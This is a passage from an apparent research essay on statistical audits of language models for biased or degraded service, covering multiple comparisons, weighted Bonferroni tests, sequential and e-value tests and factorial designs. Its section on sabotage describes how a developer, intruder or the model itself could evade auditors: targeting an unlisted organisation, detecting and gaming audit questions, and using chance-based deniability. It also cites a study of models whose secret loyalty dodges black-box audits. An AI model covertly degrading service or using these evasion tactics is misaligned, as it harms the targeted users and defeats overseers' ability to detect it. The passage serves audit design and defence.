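With shuffled identities, every dataset had at least one false flag. Flipping the residuals removed nearly all of them, but the comparison with single traits still missed two thirds of the planted interactions. This comparison did worst when an interaction pushed the answers in a direction that neither trait did. For planted effects of 0.8 standard deviations at a right angle to the combined shift, it found 35% of the interactions, while the additive method found 97%.

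The 84% probably overstates how well the additive method performs, because Rahul and colleagues planted a pattern that this method had found in real answers. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. When they put the whole interaction into one questionnaire item, the additive method found only 53%, because it averages over all the items. Separate regressions for each item found 97%, but almost half of their flags were false.

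### Rounded answers

The synthetic answers in that comparison were continuous, but real questionnaire answers are whole numbers, and rounding can itself create an interaction. Suppose a model's underlying score for an item starts at 3.1 and each of two traits raises it by 0.3. A persona with one of the traits has a score of 3.4, so the recorded answer stays at 3. A persona with both has a score of 3.7, and the recorded answer jumps to 4.

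On 150 rounded datasets with nothing planted, the additive method produced at least one false flag in 20%, against a target of 5%. This rate does not count flags as false in cells where rounding alone creates a detectable interaction. If every flag counts as false, as in the literal wording of the pre-registered plan, the rate is 40%. The other published methods that Rahul and colleagues tried did much worse, with false flags in 73% to 100% of datasets. Still, a single flagged cell in rounded data is weak evidence.

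Whether an auditor finds an interaction can also depend on the scale used to compare failure rates. Suppose each of two traits doubles a 10% failure rate, and people with both traits have a 40% failure rate. Adding the two increases predicts 30%, so the auditor finds an interaction of 10 percentage points. On a multiplicative scale there is no interaction, because doubling 10% twice gives 40%. The auditor should choose the scale before seeing the data.

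### What the audit of 13 models found

On the nine questionnaire scales, the additive method flagged an average of 22 of the 738 cells (3.0%) in each of 13 open models. The usual comparison with single traits, given the same statistical treatment, flagged an average of 52, only about nine of which the additive method also flagged.

Gender identity with sexual orientation was the strongest pairing in every model. Its 12 cells make up under 2% of those tested but a third of the flags. These flags are not independent. In an evenly filled table of three genders by four orientations, one unusual cell shifts the additive prediction towards its own value, so only half of its effect remains as a residual. The other cells in its row and column get smaller residuals with the opposite sign. This probably explains why queer men stood out in 12 models but in only 4 of them once the regression included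 a separate term for queer transgender people.

The effects were small. A typical model gave queer transgender personas 0.28 points less anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 21, than predicted from the two traits. Rahul and colleagues also tested five models on 5,000 new personas, and about half of the flagged cells were significant again. The strongest gender and orientation cells were among them, but the direction of the effect depended on the wording of the prompts. With the original prompts, 10 of 13 models gave queer transgender personas less anxiety than predicted. Only 5 of 12 models did so with one rewording, and 1 of 12 with another.

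For caste, where the cells were small, the researchers kept the persona the same and changed only two labels, first separately and then together. If the labels' effects are additive, changing both has an effect equal to the sum of the separate effects. Changing Brahmin to Dalit and rich to poor working class produced an interaction in 12 of the 13 models, larger than in a control comparison where they expected little. The 738-cell audit had missed this interaction because it had too little data. These audits measure what models assume about people and do not directly measure how well the models serve them or how often they fail.

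The low share of flags also doesn't prove that models usually add the effects of identities together. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, asked eight models to answer surveys as members of demographic groups. Real respondents with two traits held opinions close to the sum of the traits' separate effects, but the models' answers mostly reflected only one trait. For GPT-4o-mini, one trait explained the errors better than the sum did in 78% of comparisons. That figure should be compared with 40%, the rate on artificial data where the traits did add. If models also ignore traits in a service audit, a prompt that names a combination may test only part of it.

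### Why a stricter threshold does not help

Multiplicity corrections protect against chance differences, but the difference between an additive cell, where the effects of two traits add up, and either trait alone is real. For example, a model might fail 12% of the time for one trait, 13% for another and 15% for both. An auditor who tests 738 cells with Bonferroni and compares this cell with the worse of its two traits would wrongly flag it 80% of the time with about 6,300 answers per cell, and almost always with 20,000. The correction only increases the number of answers at which this mistake becomes likely. If the auditor instead compares the cell with an accurate additive prediction of 15%, the same threshold gives a false flag about once in 15,000 audits, regardless of the number of answers.

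## What a saboteur gains when the auditor does not know the target

A model may serve one organisation worse than others because of deliberate sabotage. The saboteur could be a developer, an intruder who altered the model's training, or the model itself. The saboteur knows the target and the auditor does not, so anything that makes the auditor's search take more work also helps hide the sabotage.

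### The price of not knowing

An auditor who already suspects the right organisation needs 253 answers for 80% power. With 100 candidates and a Bonferroni correction, the auditor needs 664 answers for each, or 66,400 in total. That is about 262 times as many:

$$\frac{100 \times 664}{253} \approx 100 \times 2.62 \approx 262$$

Testing every candidate multiplies the number of answers the auditor needs by 100, and correcting for multiple comparisons multiplies it by another 2.6. Most of the saboteur's protection therefore comes from the auditor having to test every candidate. Even if the correction required no extra answers, the auditor would still need 25,300.

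| Candidate groups | Answers in total | Multiple of 253 | Factor from spreading | Factor from the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,610 | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 66,400 | 262 | 100 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 862,000 | 3,400 | 1,000 | 3.4 |
| 2,592 | 2.4 million | 9,700 | 2,592 | 3.7 |

The last row is the number of full combinations of traits that Himmelreich and colleagues counted for a European audit. A saboteur who targets one such combination instead of one organisation makes the sabotage much harder to detect, probably with little extra effort. A tip that narrows 100 candidates to ten cuts the number of answers the auditor needs by 93%, more than removing the correction altogether would.

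The saboteur can also do more damage when the auditor does not know the target. If the auditor used all 66,400 answers to test one known organisation, the smallest detectable gap would be about 0.3 points. If the target could be any of 100 organisations, the auditor could detect only gaps of at least 5 points with the same number of answers. The saboteur can therefore create a gap about 17 times larger at the same risk of discovery.

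Some experimental evidence suggests that auditors do better when they know whom to ask about, though it concerns favouritism rather than degraded work. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors almost never detected a model's hidden loyalty to one politician when they did not know the politician's name, and detected it more often, but still rarely, when they did.

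### Weighting the test towards suspects

Auditors rarely start with no idea at all. The weighted Bonferroni correction is the general form of testing suspects at a looser level than everybody else. The auditor gives organisation $j$ a weight $w_j$, with the weights averaging one, and flags it if its p-value $p_j$ satisfies

$$p_j \le \frac{w_j\,\alpha}{m}$$

*Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (Wasserman and Roeder, 2006) proves that weights chosen in advance keep the family-wise error rate at or below $\alpha$, even if the guesses behind them are bad. *Frasian Inference* (2012) presents the method as a way to bring prior beliefs into a test without losing its error guarantee.

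Suppose the auditor suspects ten of the 100 organisations and gives them 90% of the 5% error allowance. Each suspect then has a significance level of 0.45%, and each of the other 90 has a level of about 0.0056%. With 253 answers per organisation, the cutoff is 14.9% for a suspect and 17.3% for the rest. The target's true failure rate is 15%, so the power is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{0.1493 - 0.150}{0.0224}\right) \approx 0.51$$

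if the target is among the ten, and

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{0.1729 - 0.150}{0.0224}\right) \approx 0.15$$

if it is not. With equal weights the power was 30% for every organisation. The bet pays off only if the target has at least a 39% chance of being one of the ten.

Giving the ten 90% of the allowance is also aggressive. An auditor who thinks there is an even chance that the ten include the target should give them about 60%. Overall power would then be about 35%, compared with 33% for the 90% split and 30% for equal weights.

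A wrong guess does much less harm when the auditor gives the suspect a smaller share of the allowance. Giving a single suspect a tenth of it raises the power for that organisation to about 52%, while the power for each of the others falls only from 29.5% to 28.8%. Wasserman and Roeder prove more generally that when a few hypotheses get large weights and the rest keep weights close to one, a correct guess gains a lot of power and a wrong guess loses very little. In the example with ten suspects, the other 90 have weights of only 0.11, so a wrong guess loses a lot of power.

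Wasserman and Roeder also studied worse guesses, and found that badly chosen weights usually do about as well as equal ones, or better, unless the effects are so large that both methods have high power. *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (2010) has a similar analysis for genetics. Both analyses consider guesses that treat hypotheses with no effect as if they had one, while the real effects keep the weight that the calculation gives them. The results therefore apply to an auditor who suspects too many organisations, but not to one who leaves the target off the list, which is the mistake a saboteur would try to cause.

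### A saboteur who can predict the search

A saboteur can list the familiar prejudices an auditor is likely to test and choose a target that isn't on the list. Accidental biases, like gene variants, don't depend on where the investigator plans to look. If a model picked up a prejudice from its training data, a list of familiar prejudices is a sensible place to start. CrowdStrike's political themes and the countries in the MIT study were guesses of this kind.

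In the example, a saboteur who knows or guesses the ten suspects picks one of the other 90, which halves the chance of detection from 30% to 15%. If all 100 organisations are equally attractive to the saboteur, equal weights are the best defence against a saboteur who has seen the plan. Any other weights lower the chance of detection below 30% for at least one organisation, and the saboteur will choose that one.

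Predictable checks have caused trouble outside AI. A Reuters investigation of December 2025, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, describes how Meta handled scam advertisements in Japan, where it knew regulators were searching its public advertisement library as a simple test of how well it fought scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names most searched for in Japan, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. According to an internal memo, they eventually found none for four days in a row. Meta told Reuters that this was not misleading, because it removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. Even if that is true, the searches would have been a poor measure of the scams that nobody searched for.

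A developer who can recognise the auditor's questions can do something even easier, which is to leave the target unchanged and answer the test well. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate that a provider has to change only two answers to hide an excess gap of one percentage point between two groups of 200 people. In the running example, the auditor who tests one suspect sees 38 failures on average and flags the organisation at 34, so the developer would typically have to fix five of the 253 answers.

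Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the real questions in a much larger set. The provider has to answer them all, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor retrieve the answers it needs without revealing which ones they are. The provider must then falsify many more answers to conceal the same gap, which gives the auditor a better chance of catching a false one by comparing it with answers obtained elsewhere. An auditor with ten suspects could do something similar by asking about all 100 organisations, but would have to pay for the extra questions. Godinot and colleagues avoid that cost by assuming a regulator can make the provider answer the larger set.

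*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that some of the auditor's knowledge has to stay private. In the paper's model, the auditor has a set of answer patterns that an honest platform might plausibly give, and checks whether the platform's answers are both plausible and fair. A platform that knows this set can always pass by choosing a pattern from it that is also fair. At least one such pattern must exist, since otherwise the auditor could condemn the platform without asking it anything. The paper therefore recommends that auditors check answers against a private dataset instead of a public one.

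### Random checks and checks weighted by harm

Game theorists have studied a similar problem since the 2000s. In a security game, a defender has too few guards to protect every valuable place, and an attacker studies the guards' habits before choosing where to strike. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) surveys the field. Los Angeles airport began using such a model to randomise its road checkpoints in 2007, and the US air marshals and Coast Guard later used similar models to set their schedules.

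One example in the survey has two guards and four targets. If the attacker succeeds, the targets are worth 1, 2, 4 and 10. If a guard is there, the attacker loses 1, 4, 4 and 5. The best plan covers the targets with probabilities of about 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.66. For the most valuable target, the attacker's average gain is then

$$\tfrac13 \times 10 - \tfrac23 \times 5 = 0$$

and it is zero for the other three as well. The attacker can know all four probabilities and still have no good place to strike. (The cheapest target gets as much protection as the third because an attacker who fails there loses so little.)

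*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies the idea to audits, such as a hospital checking whether employees have looked at patients' records without a reason. The auditor also chooses how heavily to punish violations, although harsh punishment also harms the auditor. Under the best plan, all the targets the auditor sometimes checks are generally equally attractive to the violator, and the auditor never checks targets too unattractive to be worth violating. Blocki and colleagues argue that an audit plan, like a good cipher, should work even if everybody knows it. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) studies database audits in which the auditor likewise randomises the order in which it examines types of alert, because potential violators can observe the policy.

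Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, give a simple formula for the checking rates when people might make false claims for benefits. If a false claim pays $b$, the penalty is $f$ and the agency audits such claims with probability $p$, the claimant gains $b - pf$ on average. To hold that gain at $u$, the agency sets

$$p = \frac{b-u}{f}$$

Suppose one kind of false claim pays 10, another pays 4, and the penalty for either is 20. Auditing 40% of the first kind and 10% of the second makes each worth 2 on average, and claims that pay less than 2 need no audits. Das and colleagues assume that claimants with equally good options choose the one that is worst for the agency, so their plans make the options nearly, but not exactly, equal.

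The same reasoning applies to a model audit, with power in place of the probability of a check. Suppose that harming any of ten organisations is worth 1.5 to the saboteur, that harming any of the other 90 is worth 1, and that a saboteur whom the auditor catches gains nothing. If the auditor splits the error allowance equally, the saboteur picks one of the ten and gains about 1.06 on average. If the auditor gives those ten about 68% of the allowance, the power is 48% for them and 22% for the rest. The saboteur then gains about 0.78 on average whichever organisation is the target, so reading the auditor's plan doesn't help. The auditor has to estimate what harming each organisation is worth to the saboteur. If the saboteur wants to do harm, the harm that bad service would do to each organisation is a reasonable substitute.

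Randomising is less straightforward, because an auditor can randomise either the error allowance or the answers. Drawing ten "suspects" by lot and giving them 90% of the allowance is a mistake. The target has a 10% chance of being among them, so the overall power is only

$$0.1 \times 0.51 + 0.9 \times 0.15 \approx 0.19$$

compared with 0.30 for equal weights. Loosening the threshold has diminishing returns, so an even split is best when nothing distinguishes the organisations.

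With a fixed total number of answers, the auditor does better to test a random half of the organisations than to test them all. Testing all 100 with 253 answers each gives 29.5% power. If the auditor draws 50 at random and tests each with 506 answers, the Bonferroni correction has to cover only 50 tests, and the power is 71% when the target is among those drawn. The target has an even chance of being drawn, so the overall power is 35.5%. The power rises because 253 answers are too few for a corrected test, and doubling the number more than doubles the power for a target that is tested.

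A random draw provides no evidence about the 50 organisations left out. It also works only if the saboteur can't learn the result before choosing a target or answering the questions. The auditor can publish the procedure and the probabilities, as Blocki and colleagues would want, but keep the result secret. The private dataset that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend has to stay secret for the same reason. An auditor can also need fewer answers without leaving out any organisation by searching in stages.

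Penalties can also deter sabotage. If the saboteur keeps the benefit even when caught, sabotage becomes a net loss on average once the penalty exceeds 1.25 times the benefit at 80% power, or about 3.4 times the benefit at 30% power. A developer with a reputation to lose may well face a penalty that large, but an intruder whom nobody can trace faces none, and it is unclear what would count as a penalty for a model.

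### Deniability in both directions

If the auditor flags the target, the saboteur can still argue that anybody who tests 100 organisations will find one that looks badly treated. This defence is often correct, since the unluckiest of the other 99 organisations has, on average, as many failures as the target. The saboteur doesn't need to hide the gap completely if it is no larger than the gaps that chance produces.

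US courts have already heard a version of this argument, in an age discrimination case that led to the Third Circuit's *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC* (2017). The company had dismissed about 100 salaried employees. The plaintiffs' expert found that workers over 45, over 50 and over 55 were more likely than younger ones to lose their jobs. The company's expert replied that five age groups required a Bonferroni threshold of 1% instead of 5%, and that none of the results met it. The plaintiffs' expert answered that he had tested only four groups, had chosen them for a reason and had found nearly all of them significant. (That last point is weaker than it sounds, because everybody over 55 is also over 50.)

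The trial judge excluded the analysis as "data-snooping", but the appeals court ruled that the judge had applied too strict a standard and sent the question back. A missing correction may only weaken statistical evidence, which lawyers can then attack in front of a jury, though a serious enough flaw can still justify excluding the evidence. A saboteur who argues from multiple comparisons therefore probably won't get the evidence excluded, at least in that court, but can still make it less convincing.

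The same opinion also contains a defence for the honest developer. The judges quoted an earlier ruling that even a completely neutral practice will inevitably affect some group more than another, and explained that a disparity alone is therefore not enough for liability. A critic or competitor can make almost any model look biased by testing how it treats 100 organisations and reporting only the worst result.

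A correction makes false accusations rarer, but many of the remaining accusations can still be false. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 models, each with 253 answers per organisation and a Bonferroni correction, and 100 of the models disfavour one organisation each. The auditors would flag the right organisation in about 30 of those 100 models. They would also flag at least one organisation in about 44 of the 900 models that disfavour none. If every flagged developer blamed chance, more than half would be telling the truth, and outsiders could not tell from the flag alone which ones were lying.

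The difficulty of telling a real gap from a chance one helps the saboteur and harms honest developers, who cannot prove from the same data that a gap arose by chance. More data would help with both problems, because a real gap of 5 points would remain. A chance pattern is likely to disappear as researchers collect more data, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for US judges.

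### Organisations that test themselves

An organisation worried about its own service knows which name to test, so the factor of 262 doesn't apply. It can put its own name in the prompt and run one test, with 253 answers and no correction for other organisations. If it is the target, it has an 80% chance of finding out.

If all 100 organisations do this, however, they run the same uncorrected tests that a central auditor would have run, and about five that the model serves normally will raise a false alarm. Preventing these false alarms would again take 664 answers per organisation, so self-testing divides the work among the organisations but doesn't reduce the total.

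Whether an organisation should worry about the other 99 depends on what it plans to do with the result. If it is only deciding whether to investigate further, a 5% chance of a wasted investigation may be acceptable. Its own reasons for suspicion also matter more than the number of other tests. If an organisation had a 1% chance of being the target before the test, an alarm raises that chance to about 14%. If it had a 20% chance, perhaps because it competes with the model's developer, an alarm raises it to 80%.

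Self-tests also need a baseline. An organisation that can't get a reliable one from somebody else has to run neutral prompts as well. By the normal approximation, it then needs about 540 answers with its name and 540 without, which together are more than four times the 253 it would need with a known baseline. A shared baseline would save most of this work.

An organisation that runs tests from its own account may also find sabotage that an outside auditor would miss. A developer could identify a customer by its account instead of by its name in the prompt, and an auditor who only types the name would then see normal service. But the developer can also watch for tests from that account, so the test questions should look like the organisation's ordinary work.

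The public gets a distorted picture if organisations report only the tests that raise an alarm. If about 100 companies tested the same model, five or six might independently report that it fails them more often than it should, and together they would sound convincing. Without the 94 or so clean results, nobody could tell that chance alone would usually produce almost as many complaints. Organisations that run their own tests could avoid this by registering each test before running it and publishing the result whatever it is.

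## Searching in stages and other ways to spend fewer answers

An audit that collects 664 answers for each of 100 organisations uses most of them on organisations that already look normal after their first 200 answers. An auditor can drop those organisations early and use the answers on the rest.

### A two-stage search

Suppose the auditor collects 250 answers for each organisation, keeps the 20 with the most failures and drops the other 80. The target is among the 20 about 93% of the time. The auditor then collects 600 fresh answers for each of the 20 and tests only those answers, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/20, or 0.25%. That puts the cutoff at 13.4%, and a target that reached this stage passes with probability

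$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{0.1344 - 0.150}{0.0146}\right) \approx 0.86$$

The overall power is $0.93 \times 0.86 \approx 0.80$, the same as in the audit that took 66,400 answers. The total is now

$$100 \times 250 + 20 \times 600 = 37{,}000$$

The auditor may correct for 20 tests instead of 100 only because the fresh answers were not used to choose the 20. Most of the organisations in the 20 that the model does not disfavor were chosen by chance, and their first-stage gaps average about 2.7 points. If the auditor tested the first-stage answers at the 0.25% level, the chance of wrongly flagging at least one organisation would be about 22%.

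The auditor can still use the old answers by correcting for all 100 organisations. Combining the first 250 answers with 450 new ones and applying the 0.05% threshold also gives about 80% power, for a total of 34,000 answers. However, the combined answers overstate the size of the gap.

Keeping fewer organisations after the first stage reduces the number of answers further. If the auditor collects 200 answers per organisation, keeps ten organisations and collects about 930 fresh answers for each of them, the total falls to about 29,300. But a developer who can read the questions would notice which names had disappeared and could improve the service for those still being tested. An auditor worried about this should keep sending some questions about the dropped organisations, which reduces the saving.

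### Why the cost still grows with the number of candidates

*Distilled Sensing* (2010) extends the two-stage idea to several rounds. The auditor measures every candidate crudely, drops the least promising, and repeats the process with the rest. At the extreme, the auditor decides after every answer whether to continue. The classic method for doing this is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

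For each organisation, the auditor tracks how much more probable its answers are at a failure rate of 15% than at 10%. Each failure multiplies this likelihood ratio by $0.15/0.10 = 1.5$, and each success multiplies it by $0.85/0.90 \approx 0.944$. With a level of $\alpha'$ for each test and a 20% chance of missing the target, the auditor flags the organisation when the ratio reaches $0.8/\alpha'$ and drops it when the ratio falls to about 0.2. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 organisations, the auditor flags an organisation when its ratio reaches 1,600.

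Wald's formulas give the average number of answers, ignoring the small amount by which the ratio overshoots a limit:

| Candidates | Fixed design, each | Sequential, each innocent | Sequential, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 123 | 156 |
| 100 | 664 | 147 | 456 |
| 10,000 | 1,058 | 148 | 757 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,442 | 148 | 1,058 |

Adding candidates raises only the upper limit, which innocent organisations rarely approach. Dropping an organisation takes the same modest evidence regardless of the number of candidates. The extra answers required by the correction therefore go almost entirely to the target, and they grow logarithmically with the number of candidates. Each innocent organisation still takes about 148 answers. Testing 100 organisations takes about 15,000 answers in total, compared with 156 for a target the auditor already suspects. Not knowing the target now multiplies the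 number of answers by about 96, close to the number of candidates, instead of 262.

*Sequential Testing for Sparse Recovery* (Malloy and Nowak, 2012) proves a general version for very large searches. The number of measurements needed per candidate grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates in a fixed design, but only with the logarithm of the number of targets in a sequential design.

The sequential test requires the auditor to assume a failure rate for the target. If the auditor assumes 15% and the true rate is about 12.4%, the answers favour neither hypothesis on average. The test then takes about 500 answers and flags the target only about 18% of the time.

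Malloy and Nowak also describe a simpler search that doesn't require an assumed rate. In each round, the auditor collects new answers for the remaining candidates and drops those that do better than the normal median, which removes about half of the innocent ones. Astronomers looking for extraterrestrial signals do something similar, retesting a promising frequency up to five times before an operator examines it. In the running example, the simpler search would take 11 rounds, with about 215 answers for each remaining candidate per round, or roughly 45,000 answers in total. That is more than the two-stage search needs, because each round uses only new answers and the target has to survive all 11.

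A problem about biased coins shows where the logarithm goes. Chandrasekaran and Karp (2012), in *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips*, suppose that a share $\pi$ of coins is biased towards heads and that the searcher wants to be $1-\delta$ sure of having found one. Their best strategy always tosses the coin that currently looks most likely to be biased. The average number of tosses is at most a constant, which depends on the size of the bias, times

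$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \ln\frac{(1-\pi)(1-\delta)}{\pi\delta}$$

With one biased coin in 100 and $\delta = 5\%$, this is $99 + 7.5$. The first term comes from searching for the biased coin and the second from becoming sure of it. In the fixed design, where the searcher tosses all $n$ coins equally often, the corresponding expression is $n\ln(n/\delta)$, or $100 \times 7.6$. The constants differ, so the two totals are not directly comparable, but the adaptive search only adds the logarithm, while the fixed design multiplies it by the number of coins.

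Could a cleverer search avoid the first term? Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026), in *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture*, rule this out for a closely related problem, in which a searcher takes noisy measurements of several options to find the best one. If option $i$ is $\Delta_i$ worse than the best, the number of measurements needed is, up to a constant factor,

$$H\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \text{Ent}\right), \qquad H = \sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

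Here $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error. The entropy term Ent measures how widely the difficulty is spread over gaps of different sizes, and it is zero when all the gaps are similar. In an audit with one target, the 99 other organisations are all 5 points away from it, so the entropy term is zero and there is no logarithm of the number of candidates. But $H$ has 99 equal terms, so doubling the number of organisations doubles the number of answers needed. The auditor has to ask about each organisation because an answer about one gives no information about another.

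Differences in failure rate that are too small to matter make the search much harder. If the target's failure rate is 15%, telling it apart from an organisation at 14% takes about 25 times as many answers as telling it apart from one at 10%. The theorem also assumes that one option is strictly best. If the model treats every organisation alike, there is no worst-served one to find, so an auditor needs a comparison with the baseline to know when to stop.

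Fixing the total number of answers in advance can bring back part of the logarithmic factor. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) shows that, without knowing $H$ beforehand, a fixed-budget search needs more answers by a factor of $\ln K$ on some problems with $K$ options. An audit contract that allows extra answers when the results are unclear is therefore worth having.

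### Generated candidates, paired answers and early stopping

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated audit that drops candidate biases as results arrive. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, looking for biases the models did not mention in their written reasoning.

The software sorts the task inputs into ten clusters and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 inputs and suggests candidate attributes that might affect a decision, such as gender, religion or a formal writing style. Its input never includes the audited model's answers, so they cannot influence which candidates it suggests. For each attribute, another model writes two versions of an application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. A further check removed 42% of the candidates, mostly because their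 two versions also differed in some other way.

The audited model then decides on both versions, and McNemar's test compares the decisions. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the first version and $c$ the number in which it accepts only the second. If the attribute has no effect, a pair that flips is equally likely to flip either way, so

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

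is roughly a standard normal variable. Pairs with the same decision on both versions drop out, because they contain no evidence about the direction of a bias.

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 6.0 percentage points more often when the applicant was from an ethnic minority, with a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-13}$ over 1,490 pairs. Those figures imply that the decision differed within about 150 pairs, roughly 120 in favour of the minority applicant and 30 against. The published 95% interval for the gap runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points, but it treats the two sets of decisions as unrelated. An interval that uses the pairing would run from about 4.4 to 7.6. Ignoring the pairing probably explains why the published intervals for a third of the 52 biases reported in the audit include zero.

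The same test works for a swap test with marked answers if the auditor pairs each answer naming an organisation with a neutral answer to the same task. To detect a 5-point gap for one suspect, the auditor needs about 540 pairs if the two answers in each pair are otherwise unrelated, because about 22% of pairs then get different marks. If only 10% do, about 245 pairs are enough. The auditor can use the same set of neutral answers for all 100 organisations.

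Arcuschin and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction for all the attributes that enter testing, typically 30 to 190 per model. Dropping an attribute later does not loosen the threshold for the others.

The pipeline tests in four to six stages, adding more inputs each time. Repeated testing needs its own adjustment because each stage is another chance to flag a fair model by mistake. Five tests at equally spaced points, each at the ordinary 5% level, would produce a false flag about 14% of the time. The pipeline uses the O'Brien-Fleming rule from clinical trials, which requires much stronger evidence early on. If the final test requires $z$ standard errors, a test after a fraction $t$ of the inputs requires $z/\sqrt{t}$. With 50 attributes, the thresholds are 6.6 standard errors after a quarter of the inputs, 4.7 after half and 3.3 at the end.

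The pipeline also drops an attribute when it has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance by the end. Together, the two rules reduced the number of pairs by about 40% and the total cost by about a third, from roughly $7,500 to $5,000. The sequential test in the running example saves far more, partly because it drops an organisation once the evidence is five to one against it, instead of waiting until a significant result is almost impossible.

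The pipeline also found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, over 2,500 inputs ($p \approx 9 \times 10^{-7}$). This gap is smaller than the 5-point gap in the running example, so the method is sensitive enough to be useful. With 1,600 pairs, a threshold of 0.1% and a fifth of the pairs flipping, the smallest gap the method can detect is 4.6 points.

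A long list of candidates still costs power. In a follow-up test of Gemma 2 9B with 281 attributes, a 2.2-point advantage for women had a p-value of 0.003, well short of the corrected threshold of 0.00018. (The one attribute reported as significant in that test, a lower ratio of loan to income, has a listed p-value of 0.001, which would miss the threshold too.)

The pipeline looks only for hidden biases, so it discards any attribute that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the relevant answers. An audit for unequal service should keep those attributes, because worse work is just as bad for the customer when the model cites the attribute.

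The more serious problem is that the pipeline can only find biases on its list of candidates, and an organisation that appears in none of the 30 sampled inputs is unlikely to be on that list. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this and let auditors add their own candidates. When looking for a deliberate target, the auditor should supply a complete list of organisations and use the pipeline only to test them.

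### Testing by betting

Early-stopping rules of this kind assume a planned set of tests. Other methods choose their questions adaptively but still require the groups to be specified in advance. For example, *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) selects queries to estimate a fairness measure with fewer answers. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) lets the auditor choose both the groups and the stopping point as results come in.

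The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the model serves some group badly. In the running example, each failure multiplies the money by 1.5 and each success by 0.944, the same factors as in the sequential test. If the organisation's failure rate is 10%, the average multiplier is

$$0.10 \times 1.5 + 0.90 \times 0.944 = 1$$

so the auditor makes no profit on average. The running total is called an e-process, which means that its average is at most 1 whenever the auditor stops, provided that the model serves no group badly. A result known as Ville's inequality then says that the money ever reaches 20 dollars with a probability of at most $1/20$. An auditor who reports a problem only at 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they check the total.

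The auditor can also switch to another organisation at any time. If no organisation fails more than 10% of the time, the next bet has an average multiplier of at most 1 whichever organisation the auditor picks, even if the auditor uses earlier answers to choose. Trying more organisations therefore requires no extra correction.

However, reaching 20 dollars shows only that the model serves at least one of the tested groups badly, and the money may have come from several of them. An auditor who wants to name the organisation can keep a separate account for each of the 100 and require 2,000 dollars in one account, which restores the Bonferroni correction. A target's account would need about 620 answers to reach 2,000 dollars, compared with about 245 to reach 20 dollars.

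Bets on innocent organisations also tend to lose money. The average total stays at $1, but 250 answers about innocent organisations usually leave about 7 cents. To limit these losses, Zhou and colleagues divide the original dollar among bets that start at different times, so a bet that starts after the auditor has found a bad group carries none of the earlier losses. In their experiments, the most powerful method combined these delayed bets with multipliers that adjust to the failure rates observed so far.

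Zhou and colleagues report that an auditor who already knows the failing group can detect it with as few as 15 to 25 observations. They simulated a model's accuracy on 448 science questions, with a required accuracy of 85%. In the failing groups, accuracy was between 8 and 60 points below that. For the running example's gap of 5 points, the average is about 245 observations even when the auditor bets on the right organisation from the start:

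$$\frac{\ln 20}{0.15\ln 1.5 + 0.85\ln 0.944} \approx 245$$

The denominator is the average increase in the logarithm of the money per answer. The simulated audits stopped after at most 250 observations, which would leave almost no observations for a search.

The adaptive auditor in these experiments finds bad groups by learning which kinds of question the audited system tends to get wrong. In a test on clinical notes, it learned to concentrate on the categories where the system was least accurate. This works when similar questions have similar failure rates. But a saboteur's target may have nothing in common with the other organisations except being on the list, in which case failures on the others would not help the auditor find it.

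The experiments also require a failing group to make up at least 5% of the population. If 100 organisations use the model equally, each makes up 1%, so the smallest group that would count is the target plus four unaffected organisations. That group's combined failure rate is 11%, and detecting the one-point gap takes about 5,500 answers on average, even if the auditor picks the right five. The theory allows a lower minimum, so an auditor looking for a single organisation should set it at 1% or less.

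### Varying several traits in each prompt

One answer can provide evidence about several traits. Suppose every prompt describes a user by gender, ethnic background, nationality and three yes-or-no traits, all chosen at random. Together these traits have the 30 values from the European example, where testing each value separately took about 17,000 answers. Each of the 12 nationalities appears in one prompt in 12, so about 6,700 prompts provide the required 558 answers per nationality. The other 18 values appear at least as often, and a regression separates the effects of the different traits.

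Statisticians call this a factorial design. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) recounts the statistician Ronald Fisher's argument that it gives more precise results from the same number of observations and reveals interactions that separate experiments cannot detect.

*Prestige over merit* (2025) used such a design to test GPT-4o-mini as a peer reviewer. The researchers combined 40 author names, 4 institutions and 10 academic fields, and ran each of the 1,600 combinations 50 times. Each prompt wording therefore produced 80,000 answers, including 2,000 for each name, 8,000 for each field and 20,000 for each institution. Varying one trait at a time would have taken 240,000 answers to match those numbers. All the answers concerned the same manuscript, though, so the results may not hold for others.

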